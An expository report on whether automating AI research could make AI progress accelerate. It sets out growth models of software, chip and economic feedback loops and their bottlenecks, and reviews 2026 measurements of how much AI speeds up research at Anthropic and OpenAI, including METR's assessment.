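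Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks that depend on each other. *Capability* is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work a given stock of chips does on them. Greater efficiency alone leaves the remaining tasks to the same number of people, who eventually limit overall progress. With Tadepalli's estimate of how strongly the tasks depend on each other, an AI that could do half of them would raise research output at most about sixfold, however many chips it had. At 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. Greater capability alone raises the limit but spreads the same chips over more tasks.

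Progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough, so each has its own version of r. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, on how quickly AI has become able to complete longer tasks. In a simulation that drew every input from its range of uncertainty, progress accelerated in 49% of cases. The share was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

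In this model, feedback can sustain itself even if AI never takes over every research task, provided the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. The main open question is then how quickly algorithms become more efficient, and existing estimates disagree most about that rate.

### Two technologies that help each other

The discussion so far has assumed that chips stay fixed. But better software helps engineers design better chips, which in turn help researchers improve software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. A two-sector network with invented numbers shows how the whole can behave differently from its parts.

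Suppose software and chip technology each have a β of 0.5, so that a 1% improvement in software raises the flow of new software ideas by 0.5%, and the same holds for chips. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in either one raises the flow of new ideas in the other by 0.6%. This spillover includes every way one helps the other. For instance, better chips can run more AI researchers and experiments for the same money.

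Suppose software doubles while chips stay the same. The flow of software ideas rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41. It would need to double to keep the growth rate constant, so growth slows by 29%. Chip technology would slow just as much if it improved alone. But if both double, the flow of ideas in each rises by a factor of 2^(0.5+0.6), or 2.14, so growth speeds up by 7% and the next doubling takes less time.

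Chip technology can grow 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, times as fast as software before its growth starts to slow, and software can likewise grow 1.2 times as fast as chips. A full round from software to chips and back therefore multiplies growth by 1.44. Growth in both accelerates whenever this multiplier is above one, which happens when the product of the two spillovers (here 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) exceeds the product of the two βs (here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25).

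Larger networks need a matrix, a table that lists how strongly each technology affects the flow of ideas in every other. For this pair it is:

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of software ideas | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flow of chip ideas | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The *dominant eigenvalue* of such a matrix combines all its entries into one number, equivalent to the elasticity of a single technology. If it is above one, the network accelerates. In this symmetrical case it is the sum of either row, 1.1. With spillovers of 0.4 it would be 0.9, and the pair would also slow down, though less than either part would alone.

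Software and chips must each help the other, but the help need not be equal. If chips helped software by 0.9 and software helped chips by only 0.4, the product would still be 0.36 and the eigenvalue still 1.1. If software did nothing for chips, the product would be zero, and no amount of help from chips to software could make the pair sustain its own acceleration. A firm that benefits greatly from better chips is therefore part of a loop only if something it produces helps chip designers in turn.

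### The economic feedback loop

Research also needs money. In an economy without AI, higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again, but a fixed number of workers can use only so many machines. If AI can do workers' tasks, the economy can buy more labour as well as more machines. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues about their model, describes growth as explosive when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. Part of that return comes from the goods and services AI produces directly, and part from research that makes later production cheaper.

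In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek consider the limiting case where machines can do all productive work, including building more machines. Output then grows exponentially even if technology never improves. If technology does improve, the machines might double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. They find this result robust, but the effects of automating research alone are less certain because research may hit its own limits.

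Natural resources can keep growth from accelerating forever. If land and raw materials earn a fixed 5% of income, their quantity can't grow, and technology improves at a constant rate, growth eventually settles at a constant rate more than ten times as high as before automation. For some time, most people would find it hard to tell this future from one in which growth keeps accelerating.

Growth has accelerated before without a self-improving machine. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of human population. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, 660 years to double again, and only 40 years to go from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it, so output more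 than doubled each time the population doubled. No single village or country contained the whole feedback loop. The acceleration later ended, and Forethought expects any similar acceleration to end too.

When Cunningham and colleagues define output as one AI firm's revenue instead of GDP, the feedback loop runs through the chips and data the firm buys with that revenue. They think this is already happening, and it could speed up AI even if GDP hardly changed.

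Their condition adds the strengths of three feedback routes: the software loop from the Jones model, revenue spent on training computing and data, and revenue spent on computing for research. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% more capability brings a company 0.8% more revenue, and that 1% more training computing and data brings 0.5% more capability. The training route then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. If the software loop adds 0.5 and the computing for research adds 0.2, the total is 1.1. Because the total exceeds 1, the company's AI would accelerate, although no route could sustain this alone.

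But adding up feedback loops measured firm by firm could overstate the strength of the overall loop. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a growing firm can buy more chips without raising their price much. That is reasonable for one buyer but doubtful when all the large AI companies expand together. A firm can also gain revenue by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't increase the industry's total revenue.

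The economic loop also depends on different abilities from the software loop. Customers pay for AI that is useful to them, whereas the software loop needs only AI that is good at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues call these broad and narrow capabilities, and show that the narrow ones could accelerate while economic output doesn't. AI could improve much faster at easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, than at the messier work that most businesses do. The acceleration would then happen mostly inside AI companies and barely show up in GDP figures.

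### The condition for the whole economy

Davidson and colleagues combine research and money in one model, which covers software research, chip research, general research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and the production of goods and services. In each of these four activities, AI does a share f of the tasks that people do now. According to their column, whether growth becomes explosive depends on these shares, the diminishing returns in each field of research, and labour's share of national income.

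The supply of AI labour grows when software becomes more efficient, chips get better, or the economy buys more chips. All three depend on AI labour. Suppose its supply grows by 1%, the number of people stays fixed, and λ is one.

Research effort in software then grows by f percent, and in the long run software improves by f/β percent. The same holds for chips, with their own f and β. Output grows by f percent through direct production, once the economy has reinvested the proceeds. It grows by a further f/(labour share × β) percent through general research, where the labour share appears because a more productive economy also buys more ordinary machines. Spending on chips rises in step with output. If all these effects add up to more than the original 1%, each round is larger than the last. Growth is therefore explosive when

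f(production) + f(software)/β(software) + f(chips)/β(chips) + f(general)/(labour share × β(general)) > 1

Historical data suggest a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for general research. The low value for chips means that each doubling of research effort has gone together with about five doublings of chip performance. With a labour share of 0.6, the weights on the four shares are:

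- production: 1
- software research: 1/1 = 1
- chip research: 1/0.2 = 5
- general research: 1/(0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54

They add up to 7.54. If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, growth would become explosive once that share passed 1/7.54, or 13%. If AI worked only in software and chip research, the threshold would be 1/6, or 17% of the tasks in each. In chip research alone, it would be 1/5, or 20%.

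Fully automating software research alone gives a total of exactly one, the borderline between slowing down and speeding up. Fully automating production also gives exactly one, which agrees with Trammell and Korinek's result that machines building machines produce exponential growth when technology does not improve. Fully automating general research alone gives only 0.54.

Chip research has by far the greatest influence. With these values, one more percentage point of automation in chip research counts five times as much as one in production, though the ratio is about ten in the authors' column. The thresholds are therefore sensitive to β for chips. If chip ideas become harder to find and β rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the threshold for chip research alone doubles to 40%, and the threshold for equal automation everywhere rises from 13% to 20%.

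Davidson and colleagues call 13% surprisingly low and attribute it to an assumption about how tasks combine. Their calculation assumes that a very large amount of AI work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of human work on others. If it can't, the tasks that only people can do hold back everything else, and the benefit of extra AI labour fades. A fixed 13% would then no longer be enough, and they find that growth can still become explosive only if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

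If the total is barely above the threshold of one, runaway growth may still take many decades. Just below the threshold, growth is already much faster than today. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply because each gain feeds into the next round. With a total of 0.5, the successive rounds add up to twice the original gain, and with 0.9 they add up to ten times the original gain.

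The model's best-known result is a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Output becomes mathematically infinite within six years. By the formula above, the total is 1.33. Software research contributes 1, and automating 5% of the tasks in chip research adds 0.25, which is most of the rest. A small amount of automation outside the AI companies therefore moves the economy from the borderline well into explosive growth.

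The simulation relies on recent trends in AI progress and on the same favourable assumption about tasks, so human work cannot slow growth in it. Davidson and colleagues present it as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also starts from a point AI has not reached, since people still make many of the decisions in software research. The six-year figure is best read as a measure of how strong the feedback could become under favourable conditions.

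### Forethought's odds

A Forethought note estimated the chances for each loop a year before the network model appeared. It assumes that AI has already taken over the relevant work and sets aside regulation and other human obstacles. It also separates designing better chips from building the factories that make them, which AI would need robots to do.

| Loop | Weight in the network model at full automation | Forethought's r | Chance that the loop accelerates alone |
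|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | around 1, possibly a little higher | about 50% |
| Chip technology | 5 | about 4, perhaps somewhat less | about 65% |
| Chip production | 1, as part of general production | above 1 | about 80% |

For software, Forethought cites an r of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, and values from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. These values reflect only how much less computing existing abilities came to need. Forethought adjusts upward for new abilities and downward for limited experimental computing, and ends with an r near one. Tadepalli's newer simulation uses a different method and gives almost the same odds, which mostly confirms that the data aren't enough to determine whether the feedback sustains itself.

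Forethought starts with an r of about 5 for chip technology. It reduces this to 3 because human thinking makes up only about 60% of the inputs to hardware research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips can both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones. It lowers the result to about 4 because the easiest gains are disappearing, and then by a further, unspecified amount because current chips may be approaching physical limits.

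Forethought estimates a smaller r for chip production than for chip technology, meaning a weaker feedback loop. It still gives chip production better odds because it is more confident that r will stay above one. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, which already gives an r of one, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. The argument for chip technology depends on a historical trend that could end.

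Forethought combines loops by adding their r values. Davidson and colleagues' condition does the same when every share f is one, so the two approaches agree almost by construction. Forethought also based its note on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who developed the network model with two colleagues, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

Forethought estimates that software and chip technology together have a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops together 90%. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate alone would be about 83% for the first two and 97% for all three. Forethought's figures are lower because the same facts could weaken every loop. For example, if greater intelligence turns out not to help much with research, progress in both software and chip design would be slower than expected. The wider loops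 also take much longer to complete a cycle, so even an economy that is very likely to accelerate eventually could show little sign of it for years.

### Equations without owners

The sectors in these models are kinds of activity, such as software research or chip design, and the equations don't represent companies. The pair of technologies with an eigenvalue of 1.1 could belong to one corporation or to two that trade with each other, and the result would be the same if the spillovers were the same. A finding that growth accelerates therefore doesn't show whether one project will pull ahead, and it supports neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson on that point.

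It also follows that a whole network can accelerate while every part of it looks safe, though Davidson and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Suppose one company develops the software in the two-sector example and another designs the chips. Each asks whether its own progress would keep speeding up if nothing outside the company changed. Each correctly finds that progress would slow down, because its elasticity is 0.5 and acceleration requires more than one. An inspector who asked the same question at each company would get the same answer. The acceleration depends on the two spillovers of 0.6, which neither company would find by examining only its own work.

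The loop can also be longer than any participant realises. Suppose five firms form a ring, each with a β of 0.5 and a spillover of 0.6 from the firm before it. The first might sell design software to a chip maker, whose chips go to a cloud provider, and so on until the last firm's model helps the first improve its software. The eigenvalue is again 1.1. Each firm has only one supplier and one customer in the ring, and the gains it passes on return to it only through the other four. If any firm stopped passing on its gains, the eigenvalue would fall to 0.5 and the acceleration would end, unless another firm could take its place.

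## How fast each feedback loop turns and what slows it

A loop can be strong enough to sustain itself and still take decades to change much. If each of the five firms in that ring needs six months to turn a supplier's improvement into one of its own, the first firm waits two and a half years for its gains to return. Ord calls the time for one full turn of a feedback loop its *generation time*, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The growth equations leave out generation time because they treat improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately speeding up the next.

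### Why infinite growth requires ever shorter rounds

In the Jones equation, if research is fully automated and r stays above one, progress goes to infinity by a fixed date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord showed in August 2026 that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous.

Suppose a company takes three months to build each new model, and each model's capability score is the square of its predecessor's. If the first model scores 2, the next four score 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, all within a year. Capability still never becomes infinite, because by any given date the company has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. The same would be true with larger finite gains or shorter rounds, as long as no round was shorter than some fixed minimum.

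The company's *doubling time* would still shrink toward zero. The first three-month round contains one doubling, while the fourth contains eight, or one about every 11 days. Someone who tracked only the doublings could easily make the mistake of predicting an asymptote.

Capability can become infinite only if the rounds themselves keep getting shorter. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, who in 1985 imagined AI doing all the work of doubling computer speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. All the rounds together take four years. But if the rounds last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, even though they also shrink toward zero. According to Ord's theorem, capability becomes infinite in finite time exactly when

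- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in capability add up without limit.

The second condition is easy to meet, since even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit. Ord thinks the first condition is very unlikely to hold in reality, because each way of improving AI seems to need some minimum time.

Progress can also be faster than exponential, eventually passing any given level, without becoming infinite on any date. Even in a continuous model, this happens when the rate of improvement is proportional to A log A. Ord's example is a population of A AI researchers, each with productivity proportional to the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from each other's work. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially. If it doubles every year, 10 researchers become 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three.

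| Improvement is proportional to | If improvement is continuous | If every round takes the same time |
|---|---|---|
| A | exponential | exponential |
| A log A | faster than exponential, never infinite | faster than exponential, never infinite |
| A² | infinite by a fixed date | faster than exponential, never infinite |

Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. In continuous models this middle case is narrow, because A reaches infinity in finite time even if it increases at a rate proportional to A^1.001. With rounds of fixed length, the middle case covers every rate of increase that rises more steeply than A.

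Ord finds it plausible that generation time, the length of each round of improvement, will fall for a while and then reach a floor. If each round improves AI by 10%, and the rounds shorten from a year to a month but no further, AI goes from improving by 10% a year to slightly more than tripling each year. Growth accelerates only while the rounds are getting shorter, then stays steady until AI approaches some limit, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do. Steady growth could still be dangerous, since a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of today's progress every year.

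### How long each loop takes

| What improves | Time for one turn | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration code around a fixed model | as little as seconds | one agent |
| Models, through large training runs | three months or more | one company, with chips it already has |
| Chips, through better designs and factories | years | chip designers, equipment makers, manufacturers and developers |
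| Computing capacity, through revenue | years when it requires new data centres | developers, customers, investors, builders and power companies |
| The basic technology of chip making | decades | much of the semiconductor industry |

Ord expects the shortest loop to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The longest loop in the table comes from his example of replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on advanced chips.

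A company can put a better model to work on research almost as soon as training ends, so the training run accounts for much of the generation time. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this time. A developer can improve the same model repeatedly with further training and better tools, or use more efficient methods to reach a given capability with a shorter run. They found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go. A company facing competitors might also use the efficiency gain to train a more capable model in the same time instead of shortening the run.

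The fastest loops thus fit inside one company, while the slower ones cross many, so acceleration would probably appear first within a single company. During a three-year chip cycle, a developer could complete 12 three-month rounds of software improvement. At 20% per round, its software would become about nine times better, and the chip loop would have to improve ninefold in one cycle to keep up. Chip research had by far the largest weight in the network condition, but its effect would take years to appear.

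One company can shorten its own wait for hardware by renting existing data centres, but the supply is limited, so the industry as a whole can't do this for long. Investors shorten the revenue loop by paying for computing before customers do, but they can't make construction faster. Local opposition can also stop construction. According to Cunningham and colleagues, opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

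### Limits on computing and data

Researchers test most new ideas by running experiments, so an AI that has ideas ten times as fast may only lengthen the queue for chips. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. If companies switch readily to whichever gets cheaper, one can probably replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and Tadepalli says the estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

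The pace of AI software improvement depends heavily on how large useful experiments must be. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit. If an experiment needs 1% of the computing of the largest run, a method that doubles the effective size of that run also doubles the effective size of the required experiment, so a company can run no more experiments on the same chips than before. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions.

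Training compute may limit progress in a different way, because some algorithms help much more at large scale. The transformer, for example, gives large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small gains with less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency in the initial training of language models has grown 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold.

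Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computing:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. If reality were close to this, a company's automated researchers could keep making discoveries and have no use for most of them.

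However, progress may have depended on scale partly because companies kept buying chips. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs while runs were getting larger every year. An AI with a fixed stock of chips might look for such algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A shortage of chips could then redirect software progress without stopping it. There is still reason to distrust estimates of r from past data. Chan and colleagues point out that software and computing grew together, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from the extra chips.

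Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing used for experiments and training. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulated cases, but none of them account for how limits on that computing might slow it.

Text on the internet is also growing too slowly to support even the present pace of AI progress beyond 2028, according to a forecast that Chan and colleagues cite. Developers have responded by having models attempt tasks and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works best where a computer can check the result quickly, as in mathematics and coding. AI research partly qualifies, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Checking results in biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory work.

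Researchers disagree about how serious the data limit is. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found instead that most algorithmic progress lets models get more from the data they have. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of improvement in data. Better filtering of web text seems to be a one-time gain, but developers can probably keep producing exercises for later stages of training, with AI doing more of the work.

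### Tasks that resist automation

Krier argues in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* that when AI has taken over 95% of a process, the remaining 5%, such as taste, creativity and bureaucracy, can still set its speed. If the human steps take as long as before, the whole process can become at most 20 times as fast, even if everything else takes no time.

Tadepalli's model gives a much higher limit, about 2,200 times the original research output with the same 5% of tasks left to people. Moving all the researchers to those tasks accounts for only a factor of 20. The rest comes from the assumption that much more AI work on some tasks can partly make up for too little human work on others. For example, running many more experiments might partly make up for less human judgement about which ones to run. If work on one task could not make up for a shortage on another at all, the limit would be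 20 times the original output. Even that assumes that a larger team gets more done, which isn't true of tasks such as a legal review that more people can't shorten.

The human share can fall below 5%, and Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation can outrun such bottlenecks. In software, Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work still left to people. If people do half the work at first, their share falls to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. The limit on research output rises from about 6 times the original level to 62 and then 650 times. Output can come close to these limits only if the AI has enough computing power.

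Tadepalli puts the recent doubling time at 131 days and attributes 46% of the growth to better software, so doubling with a fixed stock of chips would take about nine months. But the calculation assumes that AI takes over tasks strictly in order of length. Some short decisions may still be hard to automate long after AI can complete a month of coding. Chan and colleagues note that we have no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

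### Growth spurts

Progress can accelerate for a while and then stall because AI has improved only part of what it needs to improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They give the example of an AI system that depends on two processes with efficiencies A1 and A2. The computing costs of the two processes add up, so overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

If each process starts out using one unit of computing, the total is two units and A is 0.50. If AI then makes the second process ten times as efficient, the total falls to 1.1 units and A rises to 0.91, a gain of 82%. Another tenfold improvement raises A only to 0.99, a gain of 9%. No further work on the second process can raise A above 1, because the first still uses a full unit.

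Acceleration would continue after the first improvement only if AI also began to improve the first process, so an observer who measured progress during that improvement might wrongly expect the acceleration to last. After the first tenfold gain, merely doubling A1 would raise A from 0.91 to 1.67. If a different company controls the first process, its progress determines when the next spurt can begin. Recursive improvement across many firms could therefore come in bursts, each ending when the firms reach a part of the system that none of them has improved.

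A spurt also ends when a process nears its limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, its efficiency can at most double. AI will probably help first with work that is easy to check, such as making finished models run faster. New model designs are harder because testing them properly may require large training runs.

A small experiment by METR fits this pattern. Agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, well before the returns to human labour did. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how soon progress in other research would level off.

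### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may also become much better at improving AI without improving as much at other work. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for accelerating algorithmic progress includes only the narrow capabilities that improve AI, so the broader capabilities that customers pay for can lag far behind without weakening the loop.

Suppose successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and raise broad capability by 20%, 10% and 5%. Algorithmic progress is speeding up, but growth in broad capability slows from 20% a year to about 13% and then 9%. This could happen if scaling up present methods were enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but other jobs needed data that nobody had. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

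The separation isn't complete in practice. The narrow side would probably include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research, because results in all three are fairly easy to check. A system working only to raise its benchmark scores might also discover how to learn new skills from very few examples, which could quickly improve its performance everywhere else.

Some measures of AI progress can go to infinity even when the underlying improvement is finite. Ord gives the example of a system's average working time between mistakes, which goes to infinity as mistakes fall to zero, although the share of correct answers has only risen to 100%. METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete behaves somewhat similarly. An infinite result would mean perfect reliability on one kind of computer work, but the system might still be poor at learning on the job or at creative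 work.

### Deployment inside and outside the company

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that AI will speed up model development but doubts that the wider economy will change as fast. Before a company outside the AI industry can benefit from a better model, it may have to satisfy regulators, settle legal questions, connect the model to old computer systems and persuade its staff to use it. Krier calls such obstacles "structural, not incidental" and doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove them. An AI might find a way around some of them, but putting the new method into practice would also take time. In the 1990s, Indian drug makers avoided expensive Western research by inventing much cheaper manufacturing methods, but they still needed years of trials and regulatory work to change the industry.

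Krier also considers an economy in which nearly all trade is between AI agents. An agent asked to cure Alzheimer's disease might pay a second agent to build a data centre, and the second might pay a third to mine the copper. This economy could grow very fast without waiting for people to buy anything. But the agents would still have to build things in the physical world, get permits and test the cure on patients.

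AI developers can avoid many of these obstacles by using new models themselves first. They don't have to persuade a hospital or a bank to adopt the model, and their own computer systems are already set up for AI. Chan and colleagues expect that substantial automation of research could happen this way before outsiders notice. Krier's objections are therefore much stronger against rapid transformation of the whole economy than against rapid improvement inside one company.

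Krier anticipates this reply and thinks people overstate it. Revenue from customers eventually has to justify the cost of training, and their use of a model also helps the developer improve it. Krier quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying he can't buy $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027, even though revenue might keep growing tenfold annually, because the company would go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold.

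Using AI internally postpones these problems but doesn't remove them. A company with enough chips and money for two years could complete eight three-month rounds of improvement before it needed more revenue or investment. Its AI would become about four times as capable if each round improved it by 20%, and 256 times as capable if each round doubled its capability.

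## How much AI already speeds up research inside AI companies

AI companies have the fastest feedback loops, so acceleration should appear there first. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much their models help with research, and METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The results range from an eightfold increase in code to a doubling of the pace of progress, largely because they are measures of different things.

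### Code and agent hours

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. People wrote only part of the remaining code, because automatic tools also produced some of it.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but the fixes didn't save the company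 four years of work, because no one would have spent that long on them.

OpenAI published reports on this in September and November. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Kahn's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But running time is an input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding a better training method.

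Spending on agents has also grown quickly. In mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The November report put the median at $2,400 a day, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

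### How often agents finish the work

Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that agents working without help completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The hours refer to how long a person would need. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each of these two types and the outcomes were independent, agents would complete both without help about 20% of the time.

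According to the September report, OpenAI then made such estimates with an AI classifier that judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both statements can be true, because an agent that can sometimes do a three-day task may still fail at many three-hour ones.

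Researchers choose which tasks to give AI agents, so a rising success rate is hard to interpret. The rate may rise faster than the agents improve if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, or more slowly if researchers have started to delegate harder work.

At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. This measure is similar to the share of automated tasks in the growth models, but that share covers only tasks that people used to do. Anthropic's figure can also rise when AI takes on extra jobs, like the 800 fixes.

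Controlled tests avoid selection bias by giving every model the same task. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so a 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The task also suits AI unusually well because it has a fixed goal and a computer can check the result in minutes.

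METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take people up to 27 hours, compared with roughly one hour in March 2025. This task length, which METR calls the time horizon, now doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures what models can do on largely software tasks with checkable answers, not how much work they do in a company.

### Choosing what to do next

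AI companies still rely on people to decide which research to pursue. To test whether Claude could make some of these decisions, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. It showed several models only the work up to each moment and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

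These are moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. On a separate 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An AI that replaced the researchers would face both kinds of moment without knowing which was which. If the two kinds were equally common, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with those two success rates about 42% of the time.

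Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap the supervision closed between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

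At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the text that researchers' agents produced between January and August. This fits the view that people still set the direction, but the share of text is a crude measure, because a one-sentence decision to abandon a line of research may matter more than thousands of lines of code.

### What staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what it would have been without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases or the exact meaning of the question, and developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

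There is good reason to distrust such answers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people's answers to similar surveys are badly calibrated. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found AI tools had made software engineers less productive, and a 2026 survey in which technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. They find the size of such reported gains hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear.

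Even if the estimate of a fourfold gain is accurate, the company's AI would not improve four times as fast. Researchers may still have to wait for chips, for a training run to end or for a colleague to check the code. At Anthropic, human code review became a new bottleneck once agents produced more code.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 people there. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing used in training, and staff numbers. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

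METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work could be slower. AP (2026) reported only that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

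The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

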